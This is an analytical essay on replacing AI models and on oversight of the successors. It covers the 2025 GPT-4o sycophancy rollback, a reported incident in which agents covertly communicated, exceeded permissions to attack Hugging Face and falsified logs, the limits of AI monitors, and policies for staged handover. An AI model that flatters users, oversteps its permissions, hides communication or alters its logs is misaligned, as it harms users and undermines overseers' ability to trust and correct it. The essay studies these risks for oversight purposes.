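In a 2023 essay on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, OpenAI wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one" because it would let people and institutions adapt and make rules while the stakes were low, and let society and AI "co-evolve". OpenAI recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" to avoid situations in which a developer has only one chance to get things right.

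OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first held back its GPT-2 model. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems and thinks developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The Decoder remarked that the approach "aligns well with their commercial strategy", which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make the view wrong.

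Some evidence comes from a test OpenAI built after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI ran the test on its own models, and a test based on one known failure is weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

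Lessons from one model help with the next only if the two are alike. The inheritance argument concerns a successor that, unlike earlier models, has stable goals, so years of experience with harmless models might not prepare anyone for it. OpenAI concedes that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In the 2023 essay, it also acknowledged that the dangers of deployment could come to outweigh the benefits, in which case it would change its plans. By then, though, the company would already have built the audience that a dangerous successor could inherit.

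### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company then watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday had seen that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the faulty model for no more than five days.

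Users noticed the problem too. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. OpenAI doesn't distinguish between what it learned from its own data and what it learned from public complaints. The case is therefore better evidence that a company can quickly reverse a fault on its own servers than that it will find one in its logs.

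OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed the fault. The company's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but none of the automated tests it used to approve releases measured it. The automated tests generally gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

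OpenAI's connection to its users had also helped cause the fault. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It then judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to score well.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour stop a release, and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which might discourage flattery that people later regret. But in Oberman's model, an advisor that places more value on future approval has more reason to make people dependent on it, so this change could increase dependence.

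Flattery is fairly easy to notice because it shows in ordinary answers. A successor that gave nearly everyone good advice and misled only a few people would probably have passed the same trial. OpenAI would then have had no reason to restore the old model.

### What records revealed about the Hugging Face attack

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's July incident from inside the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, relied mainly on two sources:

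- a copy of the message board that the agents had set up without permission, with more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and written reasoning
They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. From this material, they established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They seem to have wanted mainly to find out how an automated program would score their work.

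Hugging Face could hardly have learned those motives from its own servers. OpenAI had access to the agents' reasoning because the agents ran on its systems. This supports the case for integration.

Wijk and colleagues estimated how much of the board's activity was missing from their transcripts by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity between 7 and 13 July.

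All this explained the attack after it had happened. The agents began writing on the board on 8 July, and OpenAI collected the copy on 20 July. Other agents had been using similar boards during training since May.

### Who can read the records and act on them

An assistant gains influence just by being used. Oversight requires someone independent of the company who examines the records, understands what they show and can act on it.

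Even reading the transcripts is difficult. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and many of the 1,300 transcripts contained millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read them all.

They also depended on OpenAI for material. They couldn't search its infrastructure or question the main model involved. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the broader set only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps. They understood substantially more with each return visit and revised the report accordingly. Their account would have been less accurate, even with the same logs, if they had been less persistent or OpenAI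 less cooperative.

The agreement with OpenAI excluded some of the questions that matter most for later models, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR had said that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the omissions they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this influenced some of their wording and redactions, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

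People outside OpenAI have less information. The software developer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first account of the flattering update as "relatively thin". Willison (2025) praised the second as similar to a good service outage report, but he could read it only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

Companies have since begun to give outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does, and it says they need both expertise and independence. Its first embedded evaluator, however, was the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Some evaluators argue in an open letter that companies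 should not use assessors with whom they do other significant business.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements the company signed with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Their findings would be direct evidence about a premise of the inheritance argument, which testing only the finished model would be unlikely to provide. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

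These first OpenAI assessments focus on models during training and internal use. An evaluator could find a hidden aim this way, but would learn little about how many ChatGPT users would follow a model that had one.

Companies and evaluators have also disagreed about publication. Reuters reported that in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

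An evaluator can publish a warning but can't switch off a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such work "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A state has more power, but a court case takes far longer than a change of model. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

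### When AI models do the monitoring

Because nobody could read all the transcripts in time, Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time. The copies also often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers didn't catch Sol lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

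The records weren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the log show a different action from the one they took. The researchers found only obvious, small experiments, but they might have missed subtler ones.

Companies also use AI to monitor everyday work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers use it with tools, and that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

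When a new monitor replaces an old one, it too inherits access to the logs and the trust of a team that reads only what it flags. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions a month and the old monitor flags 90 of them. If the new monitor flags only 45 out of 100, the team sees half as many warnings, just as it would if the agent had started to behave better. To tell these explanations apart, the team can plant actions it knows to be harmful and count how many each monitor finds. METR and OpenAI have carried out one exercise to stress-test OpenAI's monitoring.

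### What a less integrated world would lose

People who disconnect an assistant from their work may still use it. If the delivery coordinator's firm cut its assistant's access to the company mail, she might paste the supplier's message into a chatbot on her phone. The chatbot couldn't send anything by itself, which would prevent some harm, but it would still influence her reply. The firm would have no record of this and no access it could revoke.

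Misuse would also be harder to detect. A provider that sees many requests from one account may recognise a fraud or a cyberattack that no single request reveals. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so OpenAI must know which requests come from the same user. Watching for misuse considerably reduces privacy, because a company can only do it by examining people's conversations.

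A faulty model would also be harder to withdraw. Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator who pointed out after the GPT-4o update that nobody can roll back an open-source model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can neither make them delete it nor replace it overnight. Someone who runs a model on her own computer therefore loses the protection of a central rollback but also avoids receiving a successor she didn't choose.

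### When a new connection adds more oversight than influence

A calculation helps people decide whether a connection is worth having. Suppose a faulty model does harm *h* each day and people take *T* days to stop it, for a total of *hT*. A new connection multiplies the daily harm by *a*, because the model can do more, and the time by *b*, because people find and fix the fault sooner. The total becomes *abhT*, so the connection reduces harm only if *ab* is less than 1.

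For example, access to a firm's mail might triple the daily harm, while good logs cut the time from 40 days to 10. Then *ab* is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and total harm falls by a quarter. If nobody reads the logs, *b* stays at 1 and total harm triples. The calculation doesn't apply to a single irreversible act, such as revealing a secret, because stopping the model afterwards doesn't undo it.

Logging alone can shorten the time without giving the model more power, so a firm could record an assistant's proposals for some months before letting it act. The logs will be more useful if the firm keeps a copy that neither the provider nor the assistant can change. Someone also has to read some of the logs, including cases that no monitor has flagged, and be able to withdraw the assistant's access the same day.

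Suppose a reviewer at the coordinator's firm compares 20 randomly chosen drafts a week with the messages the drafts answer. If 2% of the drafts are harmful and the reviewer always recognises them, the chance of catching at least one is 33% in the first week and 80% within four weeks. If only one draft in 10,000 is harmful, the chance over four weeks is 0.8%. A provider with millions of conversations is much more likely to find harm that rare, so the firm still depends on the provider to look for it and report what it finds.

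## Policies for replacing a model without passing on everything it had

A firm that reads a few drafts a week won't find a new model's rare harms, but it doesn't have to immediately give that model everything the old one had. Users, employers, developers and regulators could each hold something back until they know more. They could keep the old version for longer, let permissions lapse, ask again for permission to use stored notes, hand over work in stages, announce the change properly, or make sure people can still do the work without an assistant. Some of these measures already exist, mostly for programmers and large customers.

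### What providers do now

Providers usually give programmers more warning than they give ordinary users. The notice periods below for programs come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Quartz (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* reported how long paying ChatGPT users could keep older models. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the most recent change for free users.

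| Where people use the model | Warning, or time with the old model | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free | The move began in the week of the announcement (August 2026) | The new default model answers |
| ChatGPT, paid | 30 to 90 days in recent cases | Old conversations continue on a newer model |
| OpenAI's API | At least 6 months, 3 months for specialised versions, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests stop working |
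| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | At least 2 weeks before the default version changes | The customer's settings determine whether the software switches or stops |

If requests to a retired model fail, someone has to choose its replacement. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November 2026, two months after announcing the date, and any program that still requested it then got an error message until an engineer switched the program to another model. The switch may take only a minute, since often the engineer just changes a name, and the new model can then use the program's existing access to the company's mail and database. But at least one person at the firm knows that the model has changed.

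When OpenAI retires a model, ChatGPT users get a newer one instead of an error. OpenAI also switches custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that one person sets up for others to use. When it retired GPT-4o, these moved automatically to the closest newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Creators who had carefully tested their instructions on the old model didn't have to test them on the new one.

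Notice periods can also be shorter than a customer expects. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but on 14 October 2026 it gave developers three months to stop using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without stating a reason in its list of retirements.

### Fixed versions and opt-in upgrades

A customer who *pins* a model keeps one fixed version until she chooses to upgrade. On Azure, she can set her software to switch automatically when Microsoft names a new default version or when the old version retires. She can also turn automatic switching off, in which case the software stops working on the retirement date. She can test a new version as soon as Microsoft offers it and return to the old one until it retires.

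With pinning, a new model gets a program's permissions only after someone chooses that model. Firms that buy models through an API can already do this. ChatGPT subscribers can do it for only one or three months, and free users can't do it at all, so a regulator would have to require the option for everyone to have it. Developers would bear much of the cost because they would have to keep more old models running. Anthropic, for example, retires models to free capacity for new ones.

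GitHub has recently moved in the opposite direction with Copilot, its coding assistant. Company administrators used to turn on each new model themselves. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) announced that new models would be on unless administrators opted out, and gave customers 28 days to prepare. Under the new policy, a model "inherits the default until you explicitly configure it", according to GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models*. Programmers don't have to use a new model, but no one at their company has to approve it before it becomes available to them.

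GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) describes two exceptions: open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models that require data retention. Both stay off until an administrator turns them on. A platform can therefore require a fresh decision for some new models but not others. It could add a third exception for models that can act in more systems than their predecessors.

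### When keeping the old model does more harm

The main argument against delaying a replacement is that the old model may be the more dangerous one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with the model it replaced for free users. A delay would have left those users with the less accurate model. Similarly, a firm that stayed with GPT-5.6 Sol would have kept a model that often exceeded its permissions in OpenAI's tests, which GPT-6 Astra never did.

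GPT-4o is the best-known example. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the model was fundamentally unsafe because its training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. If he was correct, a legal right to keep a favourite model would have let the people it was harming go on using it instead of moving to a better one.

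A firm can estimate roughly when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a new model prevents *b* units of ordinary harm a day, and the firm waits *T* days before adopting it. The model has a serious fault with probability *p*, other customers discover the fault during the wait with probability *d*, and the discovery saves the firm from harm *H*. Ignoring the small chance that the model is faulty when counting its benefits, waiting pays if

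*p* × *d* × *H* > *b* × *T*

Suppose the firm asks ten legal or financial questions a day and the old model gets 5% of them wrong. A 62% reduction in errors would prevent 0.31 wrong answers a day, or about nine over a 30-day wait. If *p* is 1% and *d* is 50%, waiting is worthwhile only if the serious fault would do as much harm as about 1,860 wrong answers. Apart from the 62%, these numbers are invented.

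An assistant that only answers questions will rarely do that much harm to one firm, while one that can pay invoices might do it in an afternoon. This suggests the firm should let the new model answer questions straight away but wait before letting it act. The firm would then get most of the improvement in accuracy without exposing its bank account.

Waiting also helps only if someone else goes first, because if every customer waits 30 days, nobody finds the problems during that time. Short waits probably give the most benefit for the delay. Within five days, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, so a customer who had waited a week would never have used it.

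Any right to keep an old version would need an exception for dangerous models, and OpenAI's notice periods already have one for safety and compliance. A developer could misuse such an exception to retire models that were merely expensive to run. Requiring the developer to publish its reasons would make this harder.

### Permissions that lapse

If permissions expired when a model was replaced, the delivery coordinator's new model would start without access to her mail, and the administrator would have to grant it again.

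A mail service can't easily stop a new model from automatically inheriting the old model's access to a mailbox without the developer's help. When an assistant connects to a mailbox, the mail service gives the assistant's software a digital key to present with each request. The service checks that the key is valid but doesn't learn which model will read the message. The assistant's developer would therefore have to cancel its keys whenever it changes the model, or truthfully tell the mail service about the change. A platform or regulator could make that a condition of access and send auditors to check.

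No major provider seems to make connections to mail or calendars lapse when it changes the model. Some existing controls are similar. Android removes permissions from apps that people haven't opened for a few months. In ChatGPT's business plans, administrators may be able to choose which models employees can use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. When GPT-6.1 Terra came out in October 2026, employees on the Enterprise plan needed permission for both the model and the tool it ran in, according to the Arabic edition of OpenAI's release notes, *ملاحظات الإصدار* (2026). An administrator can use this to delay a new model, but approving the model should be a separate decision from approving its access to, for example, a finance folder.

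Letting permissions lapse whenever the model changes would interrupt work. A program that sorts invoices every Sunday night would stop, and people might not notice until Monday. Users would also have to keep renewing permissions. If a provider changed its model four times a year, someone with eight connected services would get 32 requests a year, and after the first few she would probably approve them without reading them, as most people do with cookie notices.

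Allcott and colleagues' search engine experiment suggests that asking has little effect on people with a settled preference, and many users will have one for an assistant that has worked well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who approve an AI system's actions need enough information, competence and time, and must be able to refuse in practice. A user in a hurry to send an email lacks most of these.

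Better design can reduce the problem but won't remove it. If only the power to send, pay and delete lapsed, the person with eight services might see eight requests a year instead of 32. The software could also ask about a power only when she needed it, so unused permissions would stay off. Inattention, which otherwise helps a successor, would then leave the new model with less access.

In a firm, one administrator can decide for 300 people and has more reason to read the test results first. But many small firms have no such administrator and, as the Goldman Sachs survey found, no formal policy on AI, so each employee would still decide alone.

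### Asking again about stored notes

A developer could also interrupt persistent memory by withholding a user's stored notes from the new model until she agreed to share them, or by deleting them. Users can already delete their notes or turn memory off, but ChatGPT and Claude don't require them to reconsider when the model changes. European data protection law generally ties consent to a purpose and to the company responsible, so a new model that serves the same purpose at the same company doesn't by itself require new consent.

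Deleting all of an assistant's notes would make many assistants worse, because a note may record a user's allergy or a promise she wants the assistant to hold her to. It would also destroy something that belongs to her, though she could export a copy first. And, as with Oberman's memory resets, it wouldn't change her habit of following the assistant.

Showing her the notes and letting her choose would be more useful. A list of 400 would be too long for almost anyone to review, so the software could sort them by what a new model might do with them. It could pass on her signature and preferred language without asking, but hold back notes about her health, debts and quarrels until she confirmed them. It could also shorten the list by deleting, after a warning, the notes she had ignored through two changes of model.

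Holding back the notes accomplishes little, though, if the new model can still search old conversations and work out the same facts. The developer would also have to close the chat history to the new model, and users would miss it. Most people would probably accept no more than confirming the sensitive notes and leaving the rest.

### Handing over work in stages

Developers already release models gradually. OpenAI moves ChatGPT's plans to a new model at different times, and when Microsoft retires a model version on Azure, it upgrades customers region by region. A gradual release limits how many people a faulty model reaches at first, but for each of those people, the new model still inherits everything its predecessor had.

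A *staged transfer* would instead limit what the new model can do for each user. At first it might write drafts that nobody sends while the old model keeps doing the work. Next it could write drafts that people read in full before sending, and only after that could it act by itself. At each stage, someone would compare its work with a standard set in advance. This interrupts integration and lets people check the new model before they trust it.

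A firm that uses an API can do much of this now. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both the old and new models and compare their answers, speed and cost before switching. Microsoft Tech Community recommends that firms list every application that uses a model, with its upgrade policy, fallback and the person responsible. Firms should also keep their tests somewhere that doesn't depend on the developer. OpenAI announced that it would close its testing tool on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move their tests to another product, Promptfoo.

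How long a trial should last depends on how rare the feared harm is. If 1% of a model's drafts were harmful, the chance of reading 300 without finding a harmful one would be about 5%. A clean run of 300 is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require reading about 30,000 drafts. At 20 a working day, that would take the delivery coordinator more than six years.

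The hardest objection, which also comes from the inheritance argument, is that a successor with stable goals could behave well until the trial ended and then use whatever it had received. A longer trial wouldn't reveal this. But the trial would keep its predecessor's powers from it for some weeks, and in that time the developer's own tests or an outside evaluator might discover the problem. Continuing some random checks after the trial would also mean that the model never reached a date after which it no longer had to behave well.

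A developer that gives a new model access in stages loses customers if its competitors don't do the same. Someone comparing two new assistants will probably prefer the one that can use her calendar today. A rule that applied to every large provider would remove this disadvantage, while a company that had only made a promise might break it when a rival released its next model.

### Telling people that the model has changed

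The easiest measure is to tell users when a model changes. This may prompt someone to check an answer she would otherwise have accepted, though it doesn't stop influence from passing to the new model through any channel. OpenAI and Anthropic email API customers who actively use a model that is about to be retired. After a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle changes in ChatGPT.

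People still miss such announcements. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, ShaggyBeats complained that a ChatGPT setting had started using a different model without warning and that OpenAI's emails went into a promotions folder. A reply explained that the company's help pages covered the change. This is one user's complaint, but it illustrates how a company can publish a change without informing the person it affects.

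A notice shown in the assistant at the user's first request after the change would be harder to miss. It could identify the new model answering, list the accounts that model can open, and offer the old model for a while. Developers would dislike interrupting their customers, and users would stop reading the notices if one appeared after every small adjustment. Developers could show them only when the model changes or an update noticeably alters the assistant's behaviour.

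Nobody seems to have measured whether notices like these make people more careful.

### Practising without the assistant

All the measures so far assume that people could refuse the new model. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, in its discussion of the off switch, that an organisation may have the legal authority and the physical means to turn a system off, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. The paper's concern is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", and it names three things that would help: independent fallback systems, people who have kept their expertise, and tested transition procedures.

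The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but a firm can turn it into a test. One morning each quarter, the delivery coordinator's office would disconnect the assistant and do its usual work. Someone would record how many messages staff answered, what mistakes they made and which tasks nobody knew how to do. The firm would pass if it could keep going for as long as it would take to find and connect a replacement. If only one person remembered how to plan the routes, the firm would learn this before she left.

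A fallback also has to keep working when the main assistant fails. A second assistant running on the same developer's new model would fail with the first, and the paper warns that extra copies of a dangerous process can make it harder to stop. Another company's model, an older model on the firm's own computers, or a printed list of suppliers' phone numbers would be more independent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests measuring the chance of detecting a danger in time separately from the chance of intervening successfully after detection. As an invented example, suppose a firm would notice 80% of serious faults in time but could manage without the assistant in only half of those cases. It would then stop 40% of the faults. If practice raised the share of cases it could manage from half to 90%, the firm would stop 72% of the faults without getting any better at detection.

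The drills would reduce output only slightly. Four mornings a year come to two working days, and if output fell by a third during them, the firm would lose about 0.3% of a year's work. Some industries already do something similar. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks must test their continuity plans at least once a year and have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical functions. The Act isn't specific to AI, so it doesn't require staff to show that they can work without an assistant.

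A drill held under normal conditions will make a firm look better prepared than it is. Christiano expected automated systems to fail together during a war or a natural disaster, when the other company's model might also be unavailable and staff would be distracted. Employees may also cheat during a drill by using the assistants on their phones, though this would show the firm how much they rely on them.

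### Laws that treat a changed model as new

Some regulators already require companies to act when a model or device changes. None of the four rules below was written to deal with inherited influence.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the company must do | Does it reach users, permissions or memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that affects compliance, or a change of intended purpose | Have the system assessed again | No |
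| California's SB 53 | Release of a new frontier model or a substantially modified one | Publish a report about the model | Users can read the report, but nothing happens to permissions or memory |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same | Much the same |
| The US drug regulator's change plans for medical devices | A planned change to an approved device | Follow the tests and steps in the approved plan | Users may get information about the update, but permissions and memory stay as they were |

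The EU's rule on *substantial modification* applies to systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Most of the duties for these systems don't apply until December 2027 or later. An assistant that drafts emails to suppliers would normally not count as high-risk. Even for a hiring tool, the new assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and doesn't make the employer decide again which files the tool may open.

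SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before or at release, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and the largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A substantial modification also requires a report, but the law doesn't define the term. Each large developer has to explain in its own safety framework how it decides which modifications qualify. A developer could therefore change how millions of people experience an assistant and conclude that the update doesn't require a new report.

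The medical rule comes closest to a staged transfer. A manufacturer normally has to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a *predetermined change control plan*, it can get approval for certain changes in advance. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It then needs no new application for updates that follow the plan.

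An equivalent plan for assistants would state which powers a new model receives on release and what evidence developers need before giving it more. Developers could keep improving their models without asking permission each time, and users would know that someone had planned the handover. But the FDA's approach works best for devices with a narrow task. A manufacturer can test whether a program still finds tumours on scans, but there is no agreed test for whether an assistant should still have access to someone's mailbox. There is also no regulator for assistants with the FDA's power to reject the plan.

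Lawmakers could close part of this gap by amending SB 53, which already requires developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The amendment could require the report to list what the new model will inherit in each product and what happens if a user does nothing. On Android, the terms for certifying rival assistants could require a new check when an assistant's model changes.

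### The delivery coordinator's assistant over 90 days

The illustrative schedule below combines these measures for the office worker whose assistant changed overnight. It assumes that she sends about 20 drafts a working day. No provider offers it as a package, and nobody has tested it.

| | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and drafts | The new model handles all of them | Same | Same |
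| Mail | It sees only the messages she selects | It can read mail from suppliers | It can read the whole mailbox if the administrator renews access |
| Calendar | It can read appointments | It can suggest changes | It can make changes if the administrator renews that power |
| Stored notes | Her signature and preferred format | Also the notes she has confirmed | Same, and unconfirmed notes stay closed to it |
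| Sending | She reads each draft to the end | She can skim routine replies, and a colleague checks 20 a week | Same, but she still reads any reply that agrees to a date or price |
| Old model | The administrator can restore it at once | Same | The provider retires it |
| Work without AI | The office has a list of contacts and manual procedures | Same | The office has completed one morning without the assistant |

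On the first Friday, the supplier asks for another week. The coordinator selects the message, and the new model drafts a friendly acceptance. The new model doesn't have the note that this supplier is often late, because the coordinator hasn't confirmed it yet, so the draft may be more generous than the old model's would have been. But she has to read the whole draft before sending it, and she sees that the new date conflicts with another project. Withholding the note makes the assistant less useful in this case, but the required reading makes up for it.

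She reaches 300 drafts after 15 working days. If reading a whole draft takes half a minute longer than glancing at it, she has spent an extra two and a half hours. By day 30 the firm has some evidence that harmful drafts are not common, but almost none about what the model would do with the whole mailbox. The administrator should check the provider's own tests and any reports from other customers before renewing that access on day 90.

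The firm could do about half of this today. Its administrator can disconnect the mail and calendar, temporarily restore an older model and arrange the AI-free morning. Only the provider can give the new model only some of the notes, or block a draft from being sent until someone has scrolled to the end.

The schedule also conflicts with the pace of releases. If the provider releases a new model every three months, the firm will reach day 90 just as the next one arrives, and its assistant will almost never have full access. The firm could avoid this by adopting only one new model a year, though it would still be in transition a quarter of the time. Anthropic's API customers could do this, because the company's tentative retirement dates give each current flagship model at least a year. Personal ChatGPT subscribers can keep an old model for only 30 to 90 days, which is too short for a yearly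 schedule.
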